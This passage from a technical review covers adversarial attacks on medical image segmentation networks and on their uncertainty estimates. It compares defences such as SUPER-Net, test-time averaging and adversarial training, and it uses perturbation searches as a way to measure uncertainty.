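Feng and colleagues don't dispute the proof, but their results suggest that real networks, even on MNIST, are too far from its ideal conditions to benefit from it. Segmentation networks are probably even further from those conditions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights, while one U-Net layer with 512 input channels and 1,024 filters of 3 by 3 has 4.7 million, so segmentation has to use rougher approximations. Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation*, observe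 that segmentation models often rely on "relaxed Bayesian assumptions".

Feng's team then trained their own image classifiers with four Bayesian methods and attacked them with 40-step PGD, averaging over ten posterior samples at each step. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a dropout network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 4.2%, and an ordinary network's fell from 93.5% to 4.7%. The team found no significant difference at smaller budgets either.

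They also tested whether uncertainty could still identify the attacked images. They took a set of half clean and half attacked images, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the model is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, rejecting all the attacked images first scores 87.5%, rejecting at random scores 50%, and rejecting all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

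The dropout network on CIFAR-10 scored 77.0% under FGSM but only 22.9% under PGD, although neither attack targeted its uncertainty. The network was less uncertain about many PGD images than about clean ones. A developer who tested it only with FGSM would have thought that its uncertainty could reveal attacks.

A two-stage attack called PGD+ lowered the score further, to 19.7%. It takes 40 steps to make the label wrong, then 40 to lower the uncertainty, all within the original budget. Feng and colleagues found this more effective than 80 steps on a weighted sum of the two goals, so it is a good alternative to the combined loss in the third section.

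The networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were a partial exception. Under PGD+, they scored 60.2% on MNIST, somewhat better than random rejection, but 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. A more exact posterior may therefore preserve some of the warning that uncertainty provides on very simple images, although accuracy on MNIST under PGD was below 1%.

These experiments all use classifiers, so they don't establish how a Bayesian segmentation network would perform. Given their results, though, anyone who claims that such a network is robust simply because it is Bayesian has the burden of proof.

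Early evidence from segmentation was much weaker. *Efficient Ensemble Model Generation for Uncertainty Estimation with Bayesian Approximation in Segmentation* (2020) compared a dropout network with an efficient ensemble on CamVid street scenes. It used FGSM with a budget of 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 8-bit scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack lowered the dropout network's score from 66.6 to 60.2, and the network had to reject about 15% of its pixels to return to its original score. The ensemble did better at every rejection rate.

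However, rejecting uncertain pixels also raises the score on clean images, because it removes many difficult border pixels. Researchers should therefore compare the attacked score after rejection with the clean score after the same amount of rejection.

### How SUPER-Net computes uncertainty in one pass

Most Bayesian segmentation methods run a network many times to estimate how much its predictions vary. *SUPER-Net* (Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2025) computes this variation directly. It gives each filter's weights a Gaussian distribution, with one added variance per filter, and passes a mean and a variance through every layer of a U-Net. The training loss rewards fitting the annotations and penalises weight distributions that are far from the prior.

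The calculation works as follows:

1. **First convolution.** The input image is fixed and the weights are random. If a filter's weights each have variance σ², the output variance is σ² times the sum of the squared inputs. For nine inputs of 0.5 and a weight variance of 0.04, this gives 0.04 × 9 × 0.25 = 0.09.
2. **Later convolutions.** The inputs are now random too. For an input with mean a and variance s², and a weight with mean m and variance σ², the product has mean am and variance a²σ² + m²s² + s²σ². The network adds these terms over the filter.
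3. **Activation.** The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. SUPER-Net applies it to the mean and multiplies the variance by the square of the function's slope at the mean. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the function as a straight line near that point.
4. **Pooling.** Each small patch keeps its largest mean and the variance that belongs to it.
5. **Upsampling.** The decoder inserts zeros between the means and between the variances, and another convolution fills the gaps. Padding at the image edge gets a mean of zero and a small variance that the developer chooses.
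6. **Softmax.** A second Taylor approximation turns the means and variances of the activations into those of the class probabilities.

The segmentation comes from the final means and the uncertainty map from the final variances. The method can also use full covariance matrices to track how features vary together, but the experiments used only the variances to save computation.

The approximation can discard uncertainty. For example, if a feature has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the approximation sets it to exactly zero at the ReLU step, with no variance. If the feature were Gaussian, it would be positive 46% of the time and have a variance of about 0.30 after ReLU. Carannante and colleagues acknowledge that tracking more than the mean and variance could improve robustness.

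The softmax step matters more for attacks. With two classes and a tumour probability p, the approximation is

Var(p) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² · Var(logit).

If the logit has a variance of 1, the probability has a variance of 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.99. Pushing a pixel far into the wrong class can therefore make the variance of its probability shrink sharply, unless the logit's variance also grows. An attack aimed at the variance could test whether the logit's variance grows in a trained SUPER-Net.

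### SUPER-Net's results

Carannante and colleagues compared SUPER-Net with an ordinary U-Net, a dropout U-Net run 20 times and an ensemble of five U-Nets. They used CT scans of the lungs and MRI scans of the hippocampus and brain tumours, with about 10% of each dataset held out for testing. The lung dataset has only 20 scans, so its test set is equivalent to about two scans.

The table shows Dice scores without an attack. The noise is random, and a lower signal-to-noise ratio means more of it.

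| Test | U-Net | Dropout U-Net | Ensemble | SUPER-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs, clean | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Lungs, noise on the whole image, 3 dB | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Lungs, noise on lung pixels only, 14 dB | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Front of hippocampus, clean | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Back of hippocampus, clean | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Whole brain tumour, clean | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
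| Tumour core, clean | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Enhancing tumour, clean | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

SUPER-Net has a clear advantage when the noise covers only the lung pixels. With heavy noise over the whole image, all four models fail.

The team attacked the lung and brain tumour models with FGSM, and the hippocampus and brain tumour models with a targeted PGD of up to 20 steps that tried to turn one class into another. SUPER-Net's curves of Dice score against signal-to-noise ratio are generally higher than those of the other models, especially for large perturbations. But on brain tumours its clean scores were already 0.04 to 0.12 higher, so a higher score under attack doesn't by itself mean that its score fell less.

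### Are FGSM and 20-step PGD enough?

The paper gives exact scores under attack for one brain scan. The first number in each table cell is the Dice score for the whole tumour, and the second is the score for the tumour core.

| Change to the scan | Dropout U-Net | Ensemble | SUPER-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96, 0.85 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.89 |
| Random noise, 20 dB | 0.56, 0.40 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.97, 0.86 |
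| FGSM, 12 dB | 0.90, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.94, 0.78 |
| Targeted PGD, 18 dB | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.89 |

Random noise lowered the ensemble's whole-tumour score to 0.14, but FGSM lowered it only to 0.91. If the team measured both signal-to-noise ratios in the same way, the FGSM perturbation was about 2.5 times as large as the noise. A larger perturbation designed to cause errors should lower the score more than random noise does, so other perturbations of the same size would probably have caused serious errors that FGSM did not. FGSM also lowered the ensemble's tumour-core score less than SUPER-Net's (0.06 compared with 0.11).

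The targeted attack raised some Dice scores, possibly in part because the scores cover groups of classes. The whole tumour includes dead tissue, swelling, non-enhancing tumour and enhancing tumour, and the core includes all of these except swelling. An attack that turned every pixel of non-enhancing tumour into dead tissue would succeed completely without changing any of the three scores. Two of the four targeted attacks on the brain tumours swap these two classes. The other two swap non-enhancing tumour with swelling, which can change the core score but not the whole-tumour score.

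The targeted attacks on the hippocampus are more informative because the front and back parts have separate scores. But the paper gives a PGD step size of 1 without a unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step would cross the whole range, and PGD could hardly refine its direction. The paper also doesn't state whether the attacks on the dropout network and the ensemble were run against their averaged predictions.

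None of these attacks tried to lower the variance. Such an attack would be unusually easy to test on SUPER-Net, because the model's forward pass has no random draws and one backward pass gives the exact derivative of both the segmentation loss and the variance. A two-stage attack like PGD+ would not need to average over samples. The published tests show that SUPER-Net tolerates some kinds of noise and some weak attacks, but they don't establish that it withstands a competent attacker.

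The evidence on the uncertainty map has similar limits. On clean brain scans, the average variance for the whole tumour was 0.007 at correctly labelled pixels and 0.289 at wrongly labelled ones, a large and useful difference. But 0.289 can't be the variance of a single probability, because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. It may be a sum over classes or a result of the approximation, so the map is better read as a ranking of pixels by uncertainty than as a literal variance.

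The average variance also rose as the targeted attacks grew stronger, though none of them tried to lower it.

In another test, Carannante's team removed every pixel whose uncertainty exceeded the average for correctly labelled pixels in clean images. On the scan above, this raised SUPER-Net's core score under FGSM from 0.78 to 0.81. It raised the ensemble's core score from 0.81 to 0.89 but lowered its whole-tumour score from 0.91 to 0.79. The team concludes that SUPER-Net's uncertainty exceeded the threshold only at mislabelled pixels. But the threshold is an average over correctly labelled pixels, so some of those pixels must exceed it unless all their values are equal.

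SUPER-Net's shorter running time is better established. It took about 2.4 times as long per image as a U-Net, compared with five times for the ensemble and about 20 times for the dropout network. On a separate clinical set of slow-growing brain tumours, it reached a Dice score of 0.86. In one example scan it missed a tumour entirely but marked the area as uncertain, which is what a radiologist would need. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

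The same five researchers later ran a broader evaluation, *Testing the Trust* (Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, presented in July 2026). They compared deterministic and Bayesian models on several datasets and types of image corruption, measuring Dice, HD95, whether models outlined too much or too little, and whether uncertainty corresponded to segmentation errors.

All the models performed similarly on clean or slightly corrupted images, but their performance diverged as the perturbations grew. Models that learn and propagate uncertainty during training, as SUPER-Net does, tended to be more robust to severe perturbations, and their uncertainty correlated better with errors. Carannante and colleagues call these "potential advantages" for safety-critical use and make no claim about attackers who adapt to the model. The study gives some support to SUPER-Net's results under noise, but a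 replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

### Averaging over altered copies of an ultrasound image

Test-time averaging is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing system because it needs no new training. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested it on a U-Net that outlines nodules, or lumps, in the thyroid gland. They attacked one video frame for each of 31 test nodules.

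In the black-box setting, the attacker can send the model up to 500 altered images per nodule, sees only the predicted outline for each, and keeps the change that does the most damage. One attack amplifies speckle, the grain that is normal in ultrasound, mostly near the predicted border. The other works in the frequency domain, shifting the phase of mid-frequency waves, which carry much of the tissue texture.

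The speckle attack lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the frequency attack lowered it to 0.65. SimBA, a general-purpose black-box attack that changes one pixel at a time, lowered it only to 0.75 with the same number of queries.

These changes were not small compared with those in the earlier experiments. The speckle attack changed pixels by up to 0.27 (about 69/255), and the frequency attack by up to 0.09 (about 23/255). The altered images remained close to the originals on a common measure of structural similarity (0.94 and 0.82, where 1 means identical), but no radiologist checked whether the changes were noticeable.

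Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences:

- **Randomised preprocessing** makes five copies of the image, rescales and blurs each by a random amount, and averages the predicted probabilities.
- **Denoising** applies one fixed blur and a median filter, then runs the model once.
- **The stochastic ensemble** makes five copies with random shifts, rescaling, blur, noise and brightness changes. It gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority at each pixel.

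The table shows the Dice score with each defence. Recovery is the share of the lost Dice score that the defence restored, averaged over the 31 images.

| Defence | Speckle attack, Dice | Recovery | Frequency attack, Dice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.55 | 29% | 0.67 | 17% |
| Denoising | 0.57 | 36% | 0.67 | 21% |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.55 | 28% | 0.66 | 8% |

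All three defences helped significantly against the speckle attack and changed the clean score by no more than about 0.003. But the fixed blur, which involves no averaging, did at least as well as the two methods that average five predictions. Since those methods also blur their copies, much of their benefit may come from the blur. Comparing a single blurred copy with five copies blurred by the same amount would isolate the effect of averaging.

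None of the improvements against the frequency attack was statistically significant. With only 31 images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as the ones it observed, so the defences may still help a little. The defences also changed the kind of error the model made. Denoising raised the share of nodule tissue that the model found from 0.68 to 0.75, but lowered the share of the area it outlined that was nodule from 0.71 to 0.67.

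The recovery figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because Dietrich and McShannon created the altered images against the undefended model. An attacker with access to the defended system could run the same search against it. This would take no extra queries if the defence were denoising, since the same image always gives the same outline. The two random defences can give a different outline each time, so an attacker might send every candidate five times to average out the randomness. Only 100 candidates could then be tried with 500 queries, so randomness might slow the search without preventing it.

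In another respect, the study makes the attacks stronger than they would be in practice, because the search used the radiologist's reference outline to pick the most damaging change, and a real attacker would rarely have that outline. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that an attacker without it could try to move the predicted outline as far as possible from the model's first prediction. That would probably work well when the first prediction was accurate, but when it was poor, the strategy could accidentally improve the segmentation. They therefore describe their experiment as a stress test, and the fall to 0.47 is not an estimate of what an outsider could achieve with 500 queries.

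Dietrich and McShannon also propose sending a scan to a person when the five altered copies produce very different outlines. They didn't measure how often disagreement between copies identified an attacked image, or test an attacker who also tries to make the copies agree.

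## Does adversarial training make both the segmentation and its uncertainty more reliable?

The defences in the previous section mostly combine predictions from networks trained on unaltered images. Adversarial training instead trains the network on attacked images. The segmentation model that best withstood the strong attacks in the third section was trained this way.

### One training step

The objective puts the attacker's search inside the developer's:

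min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its reference label map and E for the average over the training data. One step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of images with their reference label maps.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD to find a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss as far as possible.
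3. Keep the perturbation fixed and change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked images.
4. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones targeted weights that have since changed.

In the toy network, a pixel had a logit of 0.8 and nine inputs with weights of +5 or −5. An attack with a budget of 8/255 moved the logit by 1.41 and flipped the label. Suppose three of the inputs contribute 0.7 to the logit and the other six contribute 0.1 in total. The attack can move the logit by the same amount through each input, weak or strong, so training on attacked images favours setting the weights of the six weak inputs to zero. The clean logit is then 0.7, the attack can move it by only 0.47, and the label does not change. The tumour probability on the clean image drops from 0.69 to 0.67.

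### The cost for 3D scans

Adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as long as normal training, so a 3D network that normally trains in four days would need 24 days with five steps. "Free" adversarial training avoids most of this extra time by reusing gradients. A single backward pass can produce the derivatives for both the weights and the image, but the usual procedure doesn't use the weight derivatives during the attack.

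Free training runs the same batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Five repeats give five weight updates and five attack steps from five backward passes, whereas the usual procedure needs six passes for five attack steps and one weight update. If the number of epochs is also cut to a fifth, the total compute is close to that of ordinary training. The drawback is that each attack step uses derivatives computed before the latest weight update.

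### An early test on ten medical tasks

Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, applied free adversarial training to the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which has ten tasks and 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. Their network, ROG, has only 2.6 million parameters. For each task, they trained one version on clean images and fine-tuned another with this method, using five replays and a budget of 8/255.

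To test both versions, they extended AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, to 3D segmentation. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but a segmentation can be partly wrong. Daza and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful when it pushed the Dice score below half the task's clean average. Averaged over the ten tasks, ROG had a clean Dice score of 0.74. The four attacks reduced it as follows, apparently in the version trained on clean images:

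- PGD with automatic step sizes and cross-entropy lowered it to 0.12.
- The same method with a loss based on differences between logits lowered it to 0.36.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search, lowered it to 0.58.
- FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, left it at 0.74.

FAB's complete failure suggests that it doesn't suit segmentation in this form, so in practice the test set contains three attacks.

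Daza's team then plotted the Dice score against attack budgets from 5/255 to 16/255. Adversarially trained models generally scored higher, and in most tasks their score on clean scans barely fell. The gains were largest for large structures, such as the liver, and clearly bounded ones, such as the left atrium of the heart. However, the gradient-based attacks behind these curves ran for only five iterations, so the curves are upper limits on robustness. The team also rescaled each scan to a standard deviation of 1, so if the budget applies to the rescaled values, 8/255 is only 3% of a standard deviation.

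ROG also withstood attacks far better than nnU-Net, a leading medical segmentation system, but nnU-Net had no adversarial training. On clean test scans, nnU-Net was more accurate, with a mean Dice score of 0.75 compared with 0.69 for ROG. On lung tumours, the scores were 0.69 and 0.36. ROG's small network probably explains much of this difference, so the comparison between ROG's two versions is better evidence about adversarial training.

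### Starting from a robust classifier

Segmentation encoders usually start from the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues instead start from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, then continue adversarial training for segmentation. The table shows the mIoU of one architecture on Pascal VOC under their attack ensemble, SEA. Relative compute is the number of epochs (passes over the training data) multiplied by k + 1, scaled so that the run with the least compute is 1.

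| Starting encoder | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 1 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 6 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 2 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 12 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |

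With two attack steps and 50 epochs, the ordinary encoder gained no protection, while the robust one kept most of its score at 4/255. After six times as many epochs, the ordinary encoder roughly caught up. Robust initialisation therefore seems to shorten training more than it raises the robustness a network can reach. This saving excludes the time needed to train the robust classifier, which someone else has usually trained already.

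On clean images, the robust model here scored only about two points below an ordinarily trained network, which scored 77.2. The gap was larger on ADE20K, a harder dataset with many more classes. There, the robust model scored 31.7 on clean images, while a model of the same design with no useful robustness scored 36.4. Under attack, the robust model's score fell to 17.2 at 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255.

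Architecture made a large difference too. With an older network, PSPNet, the same recipe reached only 11.2 at 8/255 on Pascal VOC.

A hospital can't apply this method directly to 3D scans, because the robust ImageNet classifiers take 2D colour photographs as input. It would first need a 3D encoder trained to resist attacks.

### Spreading the attack from uncertain pixels

Researchers disagree about whether a stronger attack during training produces a more robust network. Croce's team trained with their own attack losses and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this for one of the losses because it gives little weight to badly misclassified pixels. This helps an attacker, but training needs to correct those pixels.

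Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, report a gain from a different attack, EroSeg. It starts with the pixels that the network labels correctly but with a confidence below 0.8. At each step t it raises this threshold to

τ(t) = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t).

The threshold rises from 0.91 after one step to 0.98 after three, so the attack gradually includes pixels that are harder to flip. The attack also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Low-confidence pixels often lie along object borders, so the perturbation tends to spread from there into the interior, even though the formula doesn't include distance.

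EroSeg-AT trains on these attacks, adding the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones. It still updates the weights with ordinary cross-entropy, which may be why the attack helped here when Croce's losses did not. The table shows DeepLabv3's mIoU at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, PGD 10 steps | VOC, PGD 20 steps | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, PGD 10 steps | Cityscapes, PGD 20 steps |
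|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 60.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.8 | 33.0 | 21.1 | 52.6 | 28.5 | 19.2 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 73.5 | 34.6 | 21.6 | 53.4 | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 21.9 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 50.9 | 33.1 | 25.4 |

With seven steps, EroSeg's advantage over PGD is larger on clean images than under attack. Stronger attacks would probably lower the attacked scores further. Going from 10 to 20 PGD steps took another 13 points off the best VOC model, and SEA is a much stronger test. Song and colleagues don't report how the trained models perform against EroSeg, although it was the strongest attack in their tests on undefended networks.

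One reason to doubt EroSeg-AT's robustness is that it trains on a mix of clean and attacked images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found almost no robustness in the models they retested that had been trained on such a mix. EroSeg-AT's robustness is unknown until someone tests it with comparable attacks. Its improvement on clean images is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on the attacks used to test it.

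### The uncertainty span

None of these training methods tries to protect the uncertainty map. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects it anyway. Their evidence is the uncertainty span from the fourth section, measured here in entropy:

span = H(x + δ↑) − H(x + δ↓),

where δ↑ is the perturbation within the budget that raises the entropy most and δ↓ the one that lowers it most. A small span means that the attacker has little control over the reported uncertainty.

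Before adversarial training, an attack with a budget of 8/255 could move the pixel's logit in the toy network anywhere from −0.61 to 2.21. Its entropy could therefore vary by 0.37 nats, from 0.32 to the maximum of 0.69, which occurs at a logit of zero. With the six weak weights gone, the logit stays between 0.23 and 1.17, and the entropy can vary by only 0.14 nats, from 0.55 to 0.69.

The theoretical argument concerns two classes. Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability z, and the network assigns A the probability α. Ordinary training minimises

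−z ln α − (1 − z) ln(1 − α),

which is lowest when α = z. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. The loss becomes

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β),

and Ledda and colleagues show that its minimum is at α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should report 0.74 instead of 0.9, which raises its entropy from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. An overconfidence attack then has further to go to reach a given low entropy. Adversarial training also makes the boundary between the classes, where entropy peaks, harder for an underconfidence attack to reach.

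The proof's conclusion depends on the assumption that β stays the same however confident the network is. If the attacker could instead shift the logit by 1 in either direction, then with z = 0.9 the loss under attack would be lowest at a logit of about 3.1, or a probability of 0.96, and the network would be overconfident. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a guide for research and not a final account, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

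### What happened to real models

The team attacked 23 adversarially trained classifiers with 150 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the mean span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30. This range excludes one model with a span of 0.15, which the team marked as unreliable because its design is known to mask gradients. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats, out of a possible 6.91. These results show how much control an attacker keeps, but not how much adversarial training removed, because the comparison includes no ordinarily trained classifiers.

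The published version of the paper adds a segmentation test on Pascal VOC that does include an undefended model. It compares the robust model from Croce's team with an older convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. The test used 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 against both models and averaged the entropy over each image.

The mean span was 2.64 nats for the undefended network and 0.25 for the robust one, out of a possible 3.04. On the undefended network, the attacks could reduce the uncertainty to zero or raise it above 2.5 nats on nearly every image. On the robust network, the uniform segmentation attack sometimes failed to flip the labels and raised the pixels' uncertainty instead, so the team combined it with the stabilising attack.

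A tenfold difference is substantial, but adversarial training may not account for all of it because the two networks also differ in architecture. Croce's team had trained the same architecture on clean images, and attacking that version would separate the effect of adversarial training from that of architecture.

The attacker could also have complete control over a small region that the average does not show. The mean span would be 0.25 nats if the attacker could move the entropy of 8% of the pixels through its whole range and could not change the rest. In a 512 by 512 slice, that is about 21,500 pixels, many more than the 1,000-pixel lesion in the earlier examples.

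### Less confident, or more reliable?

Adversarially trained models are usually underconfident even on clean images. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 had a mean confidence below their accuracy, by between 9 and 39 percentage points. The most robust classified 93% of clean images correctly but had a mean confidence of about 66%. If a hospital sent every case below 80% confidence to a specialist, such a model would refer many cases that it had labelled correctly.

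Low confidence can also make the span look better. A network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero but be useless. The classifier with the second-smallest span in the ranking had one of the highest entropies on clean images, but placed only 13th of 15 in robust accuracy.

Correcting the underconfidence may widen the span again. Suppose the robust toy network assigns a tumour probability of 0.67 to a group of pixels, but 80% of them are tumour. Doubling the logits corrects the probability to 0.80. The attacker can now move the logit between 0.46 and 2.34, and the span returns to 0.37 nats, as wide as before adversarial training. The label still can't flip, so training has protected the segmentation but not the uncertainty score. A fair comparison would require recalibrating both the ordinary and the robust model on clean images before measuring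 their spans.

Attacks can also make robust models overconfident about unfamiliar images. Ledda's team used the entropy of six of the robust CIFAR-10 models to separate familiar images from images of new classes. An overconfidence attack of 8/255 on the new classes lowered the AUROC from about 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the models. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so that model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones.

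Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to attacks that lower confidence without changing the label. They propose training on these underconfidence attacks as well. Ledda and colleagues think a special defence is unnecessary, but their own results suggest one may be needed, since an underconfidence attack widened the gap between accuracy and confidence from 15 to 33 percentage points in one of their CIFAR-10 models. Even if a network resists label changes, an attacker can still cause large numbers of correct results to be sent for review.

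Ledda's measurements all use the entropy of a single deterministic network, so they don't cover disagreement between dropout runs or ensemble members, which an attacker might be able to suppress separately. They also come from photographs, while Daza's experiments on scans measured Dice but not calibration. A hospital that wants to use adversarial training should therefore measure calibration on its own scans, separately for each organ or lesion, before and after an attack on the uncertainty.

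### Small structures and unfamiliar attacks

Daza's larger gains on big organs are consistent with Halmosi and colleagues' finding that attacks on Croce's model, tested on photographs, still tended to delete small objects. Averaging over neighbouring pixels could partly explain this. Suppose a structure is 0.12 brighter than its surroundings on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of a 3 by 3 patch is also 0.12 higher inside a large organ than outside it, but only 0.04 higher on a vessel one pixel wide. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can lower the brighter average and raise the darker one by that amount, which closes the gap for the vessel but not for the organ. A network that learns to rely on such averages will therefore segment large organs more reliably under attack than thin vessels, and a mean Dice score over all structures may not reveal the difference.

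Adversarial training also protects less well against attacks that differ from those used in training. Croce's team trained models on perturbations of up to 4/255. The models kept part of their score at 8/255 but almost none at 12/255. A developer therefore has to guess how large a change an attacker could make, and training for a larger one may further reduce accuracy on clean images.

The results in this section all concern attacks that limit how much each pixel value can change. Patch attacks and VAFA, the frequency attack from the second section, don't have that limit. A patch can change a pixel from black to white, which is about 32 times the change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Good scores against PGD or SEA are not evidence of protection against patch attacks or VAFA, so they need separate tests.

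## Can a search for failures measure a model's uncertainty?

Developers can attack their own model on a new image to find out how easily each label changes. If a tiny change switches a pixel's label from tumour to healthy tissue, they can mark that pixel as uncertain. The attack can change either the image or the network's weights.

### Searching near the image

In a deep network, small image changes affect some pixels' labels more than others. Suppose two pixels both have a logit of 0.8, which gives each an entropy of 0.62 nats. The first has nine inputs with weights of +5 or −5, like the toy network, and the second has nine inputs with weights of +1 or −1. Changing each input by about 5/255 can flip the first pixel's label, but flipping the second takes about 23/255. An entropy map would show the two pixels as equally uncertain, while a search for failures would show that the first is easier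 to flip.

In *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021) turn FGSM into such a search for two-class classifiers. They assign every test input the same arbitrary label, compute the sign of the derivative once, and add it to the input at evenly spaced strengths from −ε to +ε. The uncertainty score is the mutual information between the predicted label and the strength. With five strengths up to 8/255, the first pixel's tumour probability ranges from 0.35 to 0.90 and its score is 0.09 nats, compared with 0.004 for the second pixel.

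Alarab and Prakoonwit argue that Monte Carlo dropout shifts the boundary between classes only slightly, so a misclassified input some distance from the boundary still looks certain. Their method moves the input itself across the boundary. They accept that it also flags some correct predictions as uncertain. They tested it on blockchain data, so their results give little idea of how it works on scans.

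A 2022 method applies the idea to medical segmentation. It uses the network's first prediction as the reference, so it needs no annotation, and changes the image in a few steps to increase the loss between the original and perturbed predictions. It treats areas where the two predictions differ as unstable. On medical datasets, it was competitive with earlier uncertainty methods, and small perturbations helped reveal regions hidden in the first label map.

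The method needs no retraining, only a short attack and one extra run of the network. Each attack step uses one forward pass and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes. Five steps and the extra run therefore take about as long as 16 forward passes, compared with 20 for a typical dropout estimate.

The direction of the perturbation can also come from the annotations. In *Multi-style conversion for semantic segmentation of lesions in fundus images* (2024), perturbing a photograph of the retina makes a network switch from one dataset's annotation style to another's. The method samples images between the original and the perturbed version and uses the standard deviation of the predictions as the uncertainty map. Uncertainty was high mostly around the lesions, but it was low at one suspected microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) that the network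 had missed.

Older perturbation methods had the same weakness. *Perturb-and-MPM* (2017) randomly perturbed a statistical model of brain tumours and found high uncertainty at the edges of wrongly labelled regions but little or none in their centres. *Calibration and Uncertainty Visualisation in Medical Image Segmentation* (Reitani, 2026) describes uncertainty maps for small structures in CT as "dominated by trivial boundary effects".

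### Training a confidence predictor on its own false alarms

A developer can also run the search during training, which saves time on each new scan. Lennartz and Schultz (2026), in *Adversarial Perturbations Improve Generalization of Confidence Prediction in Medical Image Segmentation*, leave a trained U-Net unchanged and train a separate network, the confidence predictor, to estimate how well the U-Net has segmented an image. The predictor uses the U-Net's features from just before the output layer to estimate either the Dice score or the surface Dice score, which is the share of the two outlines that lies within a set distance of each other.

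Such predictors often become unreliable when the scans come from a different machine. To prevent this, Lennartz and Schultz repeat the following steps during training:

1. Compute the derivative of the predicted score with respect to the image.
2. Change the images in the direction that lowers the predicted score, and scale the changes so that the average drop reaches a chosen size.
3. Run the U-Net on the altered images and compute its real scores.
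4. Include the altered images and their real scores in the predictor's training data.

Early in training, the altered images barely affect the U-Net, which means the predictor is reacting to features that don't matter. Adding these images to the training data gradually corrects this. In one example after training, a perturbation lowered the predicted score from 0.92 to 0.70 and the real score from 0.90 to 0.81. The segmentation did get worse, though the predictor still overestimated the drop.

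Lennartz and Schultz tested the method on heart MRI (the M&Ms v2 dataset) and prostate MRI (PMRI), both with scans from several machines. The U-Net's accuracy fell substantially on several unfamiliar machines. The new predictor's estimates correlated better with the real scores, had a lower mean absolute error and ranked the scans better, as measured by E-AURC, than those of a predictor trained without altered images. On several machines, the new predictor matched or beat score agreement, which compares many segmentations of the same scan and can need up to a thousand times as much computation.

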